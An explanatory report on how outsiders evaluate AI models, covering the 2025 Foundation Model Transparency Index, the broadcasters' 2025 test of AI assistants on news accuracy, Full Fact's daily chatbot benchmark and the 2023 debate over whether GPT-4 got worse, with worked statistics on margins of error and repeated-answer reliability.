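Companies published least about inputs, earning 27% of the available points on average, compared with 46% for the model and 49% for its use. IBM earned all 34 points on inputs, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. According to Wan and colleagues, companies facing copyright lawsuits have reason to say little about their training data, and those spending heavily on computing may regard the details as a competitive advantage. Google gave similar reasons for some of its blank answers, adding that attackers could use details about training data to poison it.

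IBM's perfect score on inputs shows that a company can publish all this and stay in business. But IBM may have had less to protect than other developers. It put the total cost of its model at about $10 million, and the developers thought to have used the most computing power published the least about that computing power.

IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs sell mainly to businesses, and Wan and colleagues suggest that these customers want to know more because they take on some of the model's risks. A benefits office choosing a model for its chatbot could ask the supplier about training data and choose another supplier if the answer was poor. A claimant who opens a free app can't do much with that information, so the company has less reason to provide it. The companies behind the most popular chatbots therefore tend to publish less than suppliers that are little known to the public.

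### What outsiders can do with the answers

The table lists the indicators that matter most for testing a model, with the number of companies, out of 13, that earned each point. Many of the index's 100 indicators make little difference for testing.

| What the company must publish | Number | Which companies |
|---|---|---|
| How outside researchers can get API credits | 5 | Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Writer |
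| Whether it gives anyone specialised access, and to roughly how many | 2 | Amazon, IBM |
| Code and prompts for repeating its capability tests | 2 | AI21 Labs, IBM |
| Code and prompts for repeating its risk tests | 1 | IBM |
| Code and prompts for repeating tests of its safeguards | 0 | None |
| How far its training data overlaps with its test questions | 0 | None |
| A change log | 13 | All |
| Its rules for numbering and retiring versions | 7 | AI21 Labs, Alibaba, Anthropic, Google, IBM, OpenAI, Writer |

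**Access.** Companies regularly give trusted outsiders more access than ordinary customers get, but only Amazon and IBM published approximate numbers. A company that missed the point for specialised access may therefore still provide it. Similarly, a company that missed the point for API credits might give them to researchers it knows without describing any procedure, so an unknown PhD student would have no idea how to apply.

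Twelve of the 13 companies published results from tests of what their models can do, but only two gave outsiders the code and prompts needed to rerun them. Wan and colleagues think companies publish these results because they help sell the product. Only four companies tested for risks before releasing a model and reported the results at release. Publishing a bad result on risk could help someone sue the company.

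No company, not even IBM, got the point for disclosing how many of its test questions had also been in its training data. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and the model saw 20 of them in training and memorised the answers. If it gets 60% of the other 80 right, it scores 20 + 48 = 68%, although its accuracy on new questions is only 60%. Outsiders can't correct for this without the training data, and they can't tell whether it affects two competing models equally.

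**Versions.** All 13 companies earned the point for a change log, so it doesn't distinguish between them. A log of changes to the model also doesn't cover everything around the model. xAI earned the point, but *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* found an unannounced change in how the Grok website behaved. A good log can show that a model changed in May, but if the company has no published rules on versions, a researcher may still not know whether the name she used in April now leads to a different model, or how long she has to finish her study before the old model is withdrawn.

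The five indicators on usage data cover how much people use the model, what they use it for, where they are and how long the company keeps their data. Together, the companies earned 16 of the 65 available points, and Writer, IBM and Anthropic earned 12 of those. Anthropic had published an analysis of a million conversations and another of the economic tasks people give to Claude.

No company published detailed figures in 2025 on how much people used its model. Writer could still get all five points because a company can earn a point by explaining that it lacks the information and naming who has it. Writer and IBM both said that they lacked data on how their business customers' products used the models. *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani et al.) had already found that no developer disclosed significant information about downstream impact, such as the number of users.

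Companies can also earn a point for *safe harbour*, which generally means a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test a product in good faith. To earn it, a company has to disclose its policy on legal action against such researchers, but the policy need not be generous. The paper doesn't list the companies that earned this point, which is one of seven for monitoring after release. IBM must have earned it, because it earned all seven, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI earned none. The other eight companies' scores for the group don't show whether they earned it.

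The total score is a poor guide to how much access a researcher will get. DeepSeek scored 32, less than half of Writer's 72, but DeepSeek publishes its model's weights, while Writer's model is available only through an API. Publishing the weights earns one point, the same as publishing the terms of use. Wan and colleagues report that the five companies with downloadable models averaged 50, while the eight without averaged 35. IBM and AI21 Labs account for the whole gap. The median score was 32 among the five and 37 among the other eight.

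### How much of the fall is real

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reported that the average score fell by 17 points. This is weaker evidence of a decline than the title suggests, because the team had also replaced more than half of the indicators and made several others stricter. Under the old rules, for example, a company could earn a point for a description of its model's capabilities as vague as "text generation". In 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

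Wan and colleagues acknowledge that new indicators, new companies and new ways of gathering information may all have contributed to the fall. To exclude the effect of new companies, they compare the nine that appeared in both editions, seven of which scored lower in 2025. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while Amazon, Anthropic, Google and AI21 Labs lost fewer than ten each. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16. The average fall across all nine was only five or six points, about a third of the overall fall. Much of the rest came from the four newcomers, DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, whose scores averaged 21.5.

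Even five or six points may be too much, since the stricter indicators could account for some of it. The authors' better evidence is a set of facts that companies used to publish and then stopped publishing:

- AI21 Labs had given the size of its training data as 1.2 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). In 2025 it gave no figure.
- OpenAI had named Microsoft Azure as its source of computing power. In 2025 it named nobody.
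- OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 had explained how it detects misuse and when it warns, suspends or bans users. Its o3 card had far less on the subject.
- Meta had published a technical report for Llama 2 that listed the kinds of content the model should avoid. It published no technical report for Llama 4.

These could not have resulted from a change of indicators, but they are only examples. The paper gives no total for the nine indicators that stayed exactly the same, which would have been the fairest comparison available. Three companies clearly became more secretive, two became much more open, and the other four changed too little to be sure of a difference, given everything else that had changed.

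The 2024 scores were not directly comparable with the 2023 scores either. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* kept the 100 indicators from 2023, but this time the companies supplied the information. Their reports disclosed new information relevant to 16.6 indicators on average, which accounts for much of the 21-point rise. The improvement was real, because this information became public, but it came partly from the team asking for it and could fade when companies stopped replying. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

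### Points for effort

Companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 averaged 54 points, while those whose reports were written by the index team averaged 25. Replying to the draft scores added nearly 10 points on average, almost a quarter of the final score, and AI21 Labs gained 19. IBM formatted almost all its answers like the team's sample answers. This could mean that the index measures how much effort a company's staff put into the form.

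Wan and colleagues accept that effort matters a good deal. They reply that companies use their reports to release information that outsiders could not have found, such as how they organise their staff, and that companies unwilling to write a report may be more secretive in general. To test the second idea, they looked at six indicators that require a public release, such as of the model's weights, which the team would have found without a report. Companies that wrote their own reports earned 4.6 of these six points on average, and the others earned 3.5.

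The difference looks small next to the overall gap of 54 to 25 partly because every company received two of the six points, for the change log and the terms of use. Without those points, the averages are 2.6 and 1.5 out of four, which is proportionally much closer to the overall gap. The paper's argument is therefore stronger than its figures first suggest, although it rests on four indicators and 13 companies. Anthropic's score is also hard to explain if the form decides everything. The company wrote no report, but it discussed its draft scores with the team at length and finished above Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta, which all wrote their own.

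It hardly matters to a researcher who needs a fact whether the company published it out of principle or because Stanford asked. A company's reasons matter more when people use the ranking to judge its character. Midjourney's score of 14 shows that outsiders know very little about its model, but a company with something to hide would get the same score as one that did not make the effort to disclose.

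### Disclosure and conduct

The team awards points for what companies say without checking whether it is true. It also leaves out what journalists and other third parties have found, because such sources may be biased and the company may not have confirmed their accuracy. IBM and Writer were the only companies to say what their models cost to build. Wan and colleagues praise them and note that outsiders would find the cost very difficult to estimate, so hardly anyone could catch a wrong figure.

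A company can also earn a point for a true answer that is unflattering. One indicator covers the pay, location and legal protection of the people who produce training data, and a company can earn the point by saying that it does not know. Another covers what the company pays for licensed data, and it can earn that point by saying that a contract forbids disclosure. The team introduced these rules partly after talking to companies, and they make some sense, because it is useful to know that a developer does not know how its contractors treat their workers. But a reader who sees only the total score will assume that the company did something right.

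Anthropic made a similar objection in its comments on licensed data, saying that naming the sources "does not necessarily make the development more responsible". Naming them wouldn't make Anthropic treat publishers any better, but this is a weak reason to withhold the names, because without them the public can't find out how the company treats publishers.

Wan and colleagues value transparency as a means to other ends, such as holding companies to account, and don't claim that a high score proves good conduct. They see the index as a way to push companies to publish more, and there is some evidence that this works. An earlier study of voluntary commitments to the White House found that 11 of 16 companies had published nothing about how they protect their models' weights from theft. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies earned the point for disclosing this, some with new disclosures made for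 the index. The 8 included Google and Anthropic, which had cited security as a reason for leaving other answers blank.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index also discloses its team's interests. Stanford's two sponsoring centres have partnerships with Google and IBM, and Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores. The paper states that the partnerships did not affect the results. Some readers will still doubt IBM's record score, but they can check its published report, which gives each answer with its score and the reason for it.

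Wan and colleagues expect scores on training data to rise, because the EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of that data and the team wrote its 2025 indicators to match the official template. Other information may be becoming less public. Partnership on AI's *A Progress Report on Post-Deployment Governance Practices*, which tracks how 13 organisations document the effects of their models, warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly lead companies to share information privately. A developer that shared its full test results only with the EU's AI Office would get no points for them in the index.

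## The broadcasters' test of AI assistants on the news

Outsiders can measure a chatbot's accuracy without the company's help by asking it questions and having experts mark the answers. In 2025, 22 public broadcasters did this with questions about the news. The BBC led the project with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the EBU published the results that October in *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists in 18 countries marked more than 3,000 answers, in 14 languages, from four AI assistants that can search the web: ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers to the questions that every broadcaster asked.

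### How the broadcasters collected the answers

The BBC and the EBU chose 30 *core questions* from a long list of news questions that audiences had searched for. They favoured topics that most of the broadcasters had covered, so that the assistants would have something to cite. The questions included "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and none was chosen because it might cause an assistant to make a mistake. Eighteen broadcasters translated the questions into their own languages, and four asked them in English. Some added custom questions about national stories.

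Each broadcaster then took the same steps:

1. It lifted any technical block that normally kept the assistants off its website.
2. It opened a new chat for each question, in the free version of each assistant and with the default settings.
3. It typed a standard opening, such as "Use NPR sources where possible", followed by the question.
4. It saved the answer and the links. All the answers date from 24 May to 10 June 2025.
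5. It removed the assistant's name and passed the answer to a journalist.

Finland's Yle took part in both Finnish and Swedish, so there were 23 sets of answers. With 30 core questions and four assistants, that allowed for 2,760 core answers, of which 2,709 remained after refusals, failed attempts and absent graders. There were also 353 answers to custom questions, but the report's percentages cover only the core answers. Each broadcaster put each question to each assistant once, so the test measures accuracy but not reliability.

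ChatGPT's default model at the time was GPT-4o, and Gemini's was 2.5 Flash. Copilot and Perplexity didn't let free users choose a model, and the EBU lists no model name for either, so half of the results can't be attributed to a known model version.

The journalists used the same free products as the public, so differences between API and app results don't affect the test. But the journalists told the assistants which broadcaster to cite, which few users do, and many of the broadcasters lifted the blocks they normally place on the assistants. The British think tank IPPR tested four AI tools on 100 news queries and reported in *Revealed* that ChatGPT drew more on GB News, Al Jazeera and *Marie Claire* than on the BBC. The EBU's figures therefore show how well the assistants handle good sources when they can reach them, and ordinary users may get better or worse results.

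### How the journalists graded them

In all, 271 journalists graded the answers on five criteria:

- **Accuracy:** whether the facts were right, with a separate question about direct quotes.
- **Sourcing:** whether the sources supported the claims.
- **Opinion and fact:** whether the reader could tell one from the other.
- **Editorialization:** whether the assistant had added a slant that the broadcaster's own report did not have.
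- **Context:** whether a non-expert would get enough information to understand the answer.

On each criterion, a journalist could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". For accuracy, a significant issue was an error that could materially mislead the reader, and smaller errors counted as "some issues". The journalists judged each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it.

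On 28 May 2025, Yle asked ChatGPT in Swedish who the Pope was. The answer began (in translation), "Pope Francis is the current leader of the Roman Catholic Church". Francis had died in April, and Leo XIV had succeeded him. The EBU marks two faults in this answer. The information was out of date, an accuracy fault that could plainly mislead readers, and one of the two links led to a Wikipedia page about Yle, which is a sourcing fault. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a catalogue of the errors the journalists found, the source ChatGPT cited contained the right name. The 45% figure counts each answer with at least one significant issue once, however many issues it has.

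Anyone could have noticed when an assistant named the wrong pope, but other mistakes took an expert to catch. Perplexity told Czech Radio that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, when the law doesn't regulate it. ChatGPT told the BBC that Merseyside Police had reopened a murder investigation after a court cleared Peter Sullivan, who had spent more than 38 years in prison. According to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation began while the appeal was under way. The BBC's grader called the answer unfair to the police and thought it would lead to an editorial complaint.

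Some journalists reported that checking a single answer could take several hours. Even at an hour each, 3,062 answers would take one person about a year and a half of full-time work.

Project teams then reviewed every significant issue to see whether the evidence supported it. This guarded against unfairly low grades, but the teams had no similar step to catch faults that a grader had missed. The method also didn't include a second journalist grading each answer separately, a check the transparency index team used for its scores, so it is hard to say how much a grade depended on the journalist who gave it.

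### What they found

The table gives the share of answers with a significant issue. The rows on facts, quotes and context come from the raw counts in the report's appendix.

| | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any significant issue | 36% | 37% | 76% | 30% | 45% |
| Sourcing | 24% | 15% | 72% | 15% | 31% |
| Facts | 20% | 18% | 14% | 16% | 17% |
| Direct quotes, in answers that had any | 11% | 4% | 20% | 11% | 12% |
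| Context | 10% | 23% | 13% | 10% | 14% |

The EBU's headline figure of 20% for inaccurate answers includes both factual errors and wrong quotes. When lesser faults are included, 81% of answers had some kind of issue.

Gemini had by far the most sourcing faults and the fewest significant factual errors. It accounts for 57% of all the significant sourcing faults, and without it the overall figure would fall from 45% to about 34%. 42% of its answers had no link to any specific page. In 54%, Gemini used phrases such as "according to RTVE and other sources" but linked to a different source or gave no link, which happened in no more than 4% of any other assistant's answers. The EBU suspects that the standard opening may have caused this, with Gemini following the instruction in its wording but not in its links. If so, the test itself produced some of Gemini's 72%, and people who ask their question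 without that opening would see fewer of these faults.

Results also varied widely between questions. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue, as did 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, but only 9% of answers about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup. A list with more questions about football and fewer about tariffs would have produced a lower overall rate of significant issues.

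Of the 464 answers with a significant factual error, 288 cited the broadcaster's work but misreported it. Better search alone would not have fixed these errors, because the assistant had already found a relevant broadcaster.

### The margin of error

Another set of questions and answers would have given a slightly different result. If the broadcasters had collected 3,000 independent answers, the 95% margin of error on a figure of 45% would be

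1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 / 3,000) = 1.78 percentage points,

or about 2 points either way.

But the answers were not independent, because there were only 30 core questions, with roughly 100 answers to each. If a question is hard, assistants tend to get it wrong in Norwegian and Portuguese alike, and the hundredth answer adds little to the first fifty. Statisticians call this *clustering*. They describe its strength with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if answers to the same question are no more alike than answers to different ones, and 1 if every answer to a question gets the same grade. With *m* answers to each question, the margin grows by a factor of √(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ). Suppose ρ is 0.05:

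√(1 + 99 × 0.05) = √5.95 = 2.44, and 1.78 × 2.44 = 4.3.

The margin is now about 4 points, and the 3,000 answers are worth only about 500 independent ones.

The published results support a correlation close to 0.05. The EBU gives the rates, excluding sourcing, for the six worst and six best questions. If the other 18 questions fall evenly between them, ρ is about 0.04 after removing the variation due to chance.

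More questions would have reduced the margin of error, but more languages would hardly have changed it. With 300 questions and ten answers to each, the total would still be 3,000 answers, but the margin would be only 2.1 points. Clustering affects comparisons between the assistants less, because all four were asked the same hard questions. The gap between Gemini's 76% and the other assistants' results is far larger than any plausible margin, while the difference between Copilot's 37% and ChatGPT's 36% is not meaningful.

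Individual broadcasters' results are much less certain. DW, Germany's international broadcaster, found significant issues in 53% of the AI answers it reviewed (*AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals*, 2025). If it reviewed about 120 core answers, the margin of error is about 9 points, so those answers may have been no worse than average.

These margins don't account for how the 30 questions were chosen or how strict the graders were, and collecting more answers of the same kind would not reduce either problem.

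### The comparison with the BBC's first round

The BBC had run a smaller test of the same four assistants in December 2024. The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study* reports that 45 BBC journalists graded answers to 100 questions. Press Gazette notes that the journalists were experts in the relevant topics. They found significant issues in 51% of 362 answers. In the 2025 round, 37% of the BBC's own 237 answers had significant issues.

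That is a fall of 14 points, with a margin of error of about 8. Clustering adds little to the margin because each question had at most four answers. Some improvement is therefore likely, but it could be anywhere from 6 to 22 points. Significant accuracy faults fell from 31% to 25%, which is within the margin of about 7 points. ChatGPT's default model was GPT-4o in both rounds, and its accuracy did not improve.

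The two rounds also differed in ways that could have affected the result. The 2025 questions had to be finalized earlier, so fewer of them were about developing stories, which assistants handle badly. This probably made the second round easier. The BBC also used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free ones in the second. The paid versions were not necessarily better. When the Columbia Journalism Review tested eight AI search tools in 2025, the premium ones gave confidently wrong answers more often than the free ones.

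The assistants also refused less often, with refusals falling from 3% of questions in the first round to 0.5% in the second. The EBU left refusals out of its percentages, so an assistant that refused every difficult question would have looked more accurate. Leaving them out hardly affected the results, because there were only 17 refusals in the second round.

### Objections to the test

The broadcasters count as independent evaluators, but they had a good deal to gain if the assistants did badly. The graders worked for the publishers whose news the assistants were summarising. The broadcasters want more control over how AI companies use their material, and they cite the results when they lobby regulators. CBC/Radio-Canada, whose journalists graded ChatGPT, is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement.

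The graders marked answers with the assistants' names removed, according to the EBU's description of its method and DW, a German broadcaster that took part. The Canadian lawsuit would be a serious problem for the ChatGPT results if the graders had known which assistant they were marking. Some may still have guessed, since ARD, another German broadcaster, remarked that Gemini's constantly changing way of presenting sources stood out.

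Hiding the assistants' names protects their ranking from bias much better than it protects the 45% figure, because every grader knew that a machine had written the answer. A journalist who dislikes AI summaries could have been equally harsh on all four assistants. The broadcasters could have tested for this by mixing in short answers written by people and grading them in the same way. The EBU accepts that all news organisations occasionally make errors of this kind, but without such a comparison nobody knows how a human writer would have scored.

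The objection about sourcing is more serious for the way people have reported the study. An answer can have a sourcing fault and still be true. If a claimant asks about benefits and an assistant gives the right savings limit with no link, the answer is true but hard to check, and the EBU's rules would count it as a significant issue. In one case, Gemini correctly answered a Dutch question about whether Türkiye is in the EU, then added that such a basic fact needed no link. DW's article therefore overstates the result when it says that the assistants misrepresent news content 45% of the time. The 20% figure for accuracy better measures how often the answers were materially wrong, though faults of context and attribution can also mislead people.

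There is still a good case for counting sourcing. Without a usable link, readers can't catch the other errors, and a broadcaster may be blamed for something it never reported. But a test that counts sourcing can rank two assistants in the opposite order from a test of whether they repeat false claims. In August 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested ten chatbots on false claims circulating online. The Decoder reports that Gemini repeated them in about 17% of cases and Perplexity in 47%. In the broadcasters' test, Gemini came last and Perplexity came first.

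### How the companies responded

The companies said little about the findings themselves, so Deccan Herald's *AI assistants make widespread errors about the news, new research shows* relied on earlier statements. Google had said that it welcomes feedback on Gemini, and OpenAI and Microsoft had said that they were working to reduce hallucinations. Perplexity's website claimed 93.9% factual accuracy for one of its "Deep Research" modes, but the broadcasters had tested the default free version. After the BBC's first round, OpenAI had replied that it helps 300 million weekly users discover "quality content" through summaries, quotes and links, which doesn't address whether the summaries and quotes are accurate.

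### What has changed since

The assistants have changed since the journalists tested them. By the time the report came out, ChatGPT's free default had already moved from GPT-4o to a version of GPT-5, and OpenAI and Google have since released much newer models. The 45% figure was measured in mid-2025 and doesn't give the error rate of today's chatbots.

The EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026 it was still quoting the October 2025 figures at a UN side event (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). By then the share of people using chatbots for news had risen from 7% to 10%, according to the Reuters Institute's annual surveys.

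The closest thing to a follow-up was *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) by NPR, the American public broadcaster, which had taken part in the 2025 study. NPR worked with NewsGuard to write two questions about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. One question was neutral and the other assumed the story was true, for example by asking why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In July 2026 they put the 30 questions to six chatbots. An answer passed only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed it accurately somewhere in the text and reached the right conclusion. About three-quarters of the answers passed.

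This is encouraging, especially because these questions were designed to be difficult and the EBU's were not. But it doesn't show how far accuracy has improved since 2025, because NPR checked only the central claim, ignored most other errors, and asked everything in English.

NPR added the comparison that the broadcasters' test lacked. It ran the same questions through four search engines and counted a failure when the only relevant links on the first page repeated the false story. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines, while the AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often. These summaries matter more now than in 2025, when the EBU left Google's out because they didn't appear for most of its core questions. In NPR's test, Google's summaries appeared for 27 of the 30 questions.

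Research from Washington University in St. Louis, cited by NPR, found that the linked sources did not support about one in nine claims in Google's summaries. Only a small fraction of those unsupported claims were fabricated, which is consistent with the objection that a bad citation often accompanies a true statement. The measured failure rate also depends heavily on whether researchers count claims or whole answers. If an answer contains ten claims and each has an independent one-in-nine chance of lacking support, the chance that at least one lacks it is 1 − (8/9)¹⁰, or 69%.

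Google disputed NPR's method, saying that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and that such questions are rare. Google's point about context is fair in some cases, but a caveat can come too late. Meta AI presented a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France as a report by the magazine *Le Point* and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

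Other tests in 2026 were less reassuring. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail*, found that ten Western chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 24% of the time, while seven Chinese ones failed 53% of the time. The Chinese chatbots did worse mainly because they often declined to answer. NewsGuard counts that as a failure, whereas the EBU would have excluded it. The press freedom group RSF found that chatbots gave users material from sanctioned Russian outlets, according to Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026). Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, got misinformation from several models even after publishing corrections.

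Repeating the test with the same questions would now exaggerate how much the products had improved. Google told NPR that it had already updated some of the answers, and the failed questions that NPR shared with Microsoft no longer produce a summary. These changes help the public if the original answers were wrong, but researchers need new questions to measure broader improvement. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six chatbots on news stories that were typically less than 24 hours old. This leaves companies little time to correct an answer and covers the breaking news that the broadcasters' test mostly missed.

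## Full Fact's benchmark and the measurement of reliability

The broadcasters asked each assistant each question once, so their test couldn't show whether a wrong answer was typical or a one-off. In 2026 Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began to measure this by putting the same questions to leading chatbots every day. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from its Public Interest AI Trust Benchmark, came out in October. The title refers to an answer that changed from one day to the next.

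### From a trial to a daily test

The charity had already run a simpler trial. Starting in February 2026, its reporters put a neutrally worded question about a claim to ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models shortly before publishing each fact check, then asked again after publication. In the first five months, Full Fact identified 39 major errors, many of them about fake or mislabelled pictures. Several entries in its list cover more than one model, so the number of wrong answers was closer to 70. The charity didn't say how many answers it had collected, so readers can't calculate an error rate from either number.

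Some answers improved after a fact check appeared. Every model that had mistaken a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window for a real one later got it right. But one answer before publication and one after aren't enough to separate the effect of the fact check from chance. A model that is right half the time at random will go from wrong to right in about a quarter of such pairs. Some of the corrected answers cited Full Fact's own articles, which is better evidence that the fact checks had an effect. Grok withdrew a false claim about what New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, had said, but then wrongly denied that he was the mayor.

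OpenAI and Google both objected that Full Fact had used the API, which most people don't use. Google added that the Gemini models were out of date, which is a fair complaint, and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims. But Google ran that check after Full Fact had contacted the company, when the fact checks were already online.

For its benchmark, Full Fact's fact checkers and data scientists put the same questions to AI chatbots every day for ten weeks. For the first report, they marked the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* reports that five models were tested. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish report from 15 October on what appears to be the same test,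 names them as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok.

Full Fact scores the answers on five criteria:

- **Factuality:** whether the claims are accurate and fit the evidence.
- **Transparency:** whether the chatbot cites good sources and admits uncertainty.
- **Timeliness:** whether the information is current.
- **Consistency:** whether the chatbot gives materially the same answer over time and when someone rewords the question.
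- **Civic responsibility:** whether answers on democratic questions are balanced and avoid spreading misinformation.

The models answered many of the questions accurately and reliably, and none repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive civic questions. But they sometimes gave old figures as current, and several presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied in all four nations. Full Fact also found clear inconsistencies in "a handful of cases", including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer.

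How serious a handful of inconsistencies is depends on whether Full Fact was counting combinations of model and question or individual answers. Five models and 22 questions make 110 combinations, so five inconsistent ones would be about 5%. Daily testing over ten weeks would produce 7,700 answers, and five bad ones would be less than 0.1%, a very good record.

The criteria for timeliness and consistency can also conflict when the right answer changes. Asl (2026), in *Scottish council corrects outdated asylum seeker support figure*, notes that asylum seekers in catered accommodation have received £9.95 a week since June 2025, but Stirling Council's website still gave the old figure of £8.86. A chatbot that kept answering £8.86 after the rate rose would have been consistent but wrong. Evaluators therefore have to update the benchmark's reference answers and mark each response against the facts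 on the day it was given.

### Being right every time

Suppose a chatbot has an 80% chance of answering a question correctly, and each try is independent of the others. The chance that it is right on all five of five tries is

0.8⁵ = 0.328, or about 33%.

If a chatbot answers correctly 80% of the time and its answers are independent, the chance that five answers are all correct is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%. The higher figure is useful to a programmer who can generate five pieces of code and keep one that works. The lower figure is the relevant one for five people asking about their benefits, because each of them sees only one answer and can't tell whether it is wrong.

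A tester has to repeat each question, apply this formula to the chatbot's accuracy on that question, and then average the results. Applying it to overall accuracy would hide differences in reliability. The two benefits chatbots described at the start are both 90% accurate, but chatbot A always fails the same 10 questions and is right five times out of five on the other 90. Chatbot B has a 90% chance of being right on every question, so it is right all five times on only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of them.

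The true chance of a right answer is unknown, so testers estimate it from a limited number of tries. If a chatbot is right on *c* tries out of *n*, the usual estimate of its chance of being right *k* times in a row is the share of all possible groups of *k* tries that contain no mistake:

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. With 8 right answers out of 10 and *k* = 5, that is 56/252, or 22%. Raising the observed 80% to the fifth power gives 33%, which is too high on average, because lucky runs push a fifth power up by more than unlucky runs pull it down.

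A short run of correct answers is weak evidence of reliability. The chatbot that answers correctly 80% of the time will get five out of five a third of the time, and a tester who stops there will think it is perfect. Seventy correct answers in a row, one a day for ten weeks, are much stronger evidence. At the usual 95% confidence level, they rule out a success rate below about 96%, provided that the days are independent and the chatbot has not changed. Detecting rare errors also takes a long series. If a chatbot gets a question wrong 2% of the time, the chance of seeing an error is only 10% in five tries but 76% in 70.

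Average scores can hide these errors. The Open Data Institute (ODI) tested models on questions about British government services and found them generally accurate, but the quality of their answers varied a great deal, with a "long tail" of answers that were significantly wrong. A good average doesn't help someone who asks about capital gains tax and gets one of those answers.

### Why an answer changes overnight

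A chatbot may answer a question wrongly on Sunday and correctly on Monday even if nothing has changed. Suppose it is right 90% of the time, at random, and researchers ask it the same question every day for ten weeks. Each of the 69 pairs of consecutive days has a 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 chance of a wrong answer followed by a right one, so the researchers should expect about six such pairs from chance alone.

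The other possible causes, each of which needs its own test, are different wording, a new model version and, for chatbots that search the web, a different source.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation | Ask the same question 20 times on one day, in new chats, with the version and settings fixed | The 20 answers disagree |
| Sensitivity to wording | Ask five versions of the question, 20 times each, on the same day | Some wordings do worse than others by more than chance allows |
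| A new model version | Run the old and new versions side by side on the same wording, 20 times each | The two versions differ by more than chance allows |
| A different source | Save the pages the chatbot cites, then give it each page with search turned off | Wrong answers follow one of the pages |

If a chatbot is right on 4 of 20 tries on Sunday and 16 of 20 on Monday, the difference is 60 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 25 points, so chance is a very poor explanation. The cause could be a change in the model, the system prompt or the search results. Search results could easily have this effect, since a chatbot that found Stirling Council's page on Sunday and the government's on Monday would go from wrong to right without any change to the model.

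Researchers can run an old version beside a new one only if the company still offers both through its API. Otherwise, they have to look for a pattern over time. Random errors should be scattered through the ten weeks, whereas a new version usually produces a lasting shift, say from right nearly every day to wrong nearly every day. The main advantage of Full Fact's daily series over its earlier trial is that it can reveal such a shift, which researchers may be able to check against a date in the company's change log. One answer a day can't show how much the answers vary within a day, so repeating each question 20 times a day for a few days would make the rest of the series easier to interpret.

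Sensitivity to wording is probably the hardest of these to measure well, because there is no natural list of ways to ask a question, and a small change that a researcher considers harmless may change what the question means. ODI found that models given examples to follow, which programmers often supply to get better answers, wrote less and became less accurate, relying more on information that the government's website didn't support.

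### The 2023 dispute about ChatGPT

Researchers had already argued over an apparent change between versions. In the summer of 2023, many users complained that ChatGPT was getting worse. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, of Stanford and Berkeley, seemed to confirm the decline in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They used the API to compare the March version of GPT-4 with the June version, and did the same for its predecessor, GPT-3.5.

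In one test, GPT-4 had to determine whether a number was prime. Its accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. In another, it had to write short computer programs, and the share that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, replied within days in *Is GPT-4 Getting Worse over Time?* They pointed out that every number in the first test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100% and one that never did would have scored zero, even if neither could identify primes. When they added numbers that weren't prime, the March version called almost every number prime and the June version almost none. They argued that both versions were guessing and that only GPT-4's usual guess had changed.

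The June version put formatting marks around the programs it wrote. These marks display code neatly in a chat window, but they stop it from running if a script copies the whole reply. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the study had measured a change in *behaviour* (what a model does when prompted in a particular way) but hadn't shown a loss of *ability* (what it can do with the prompt that works best).

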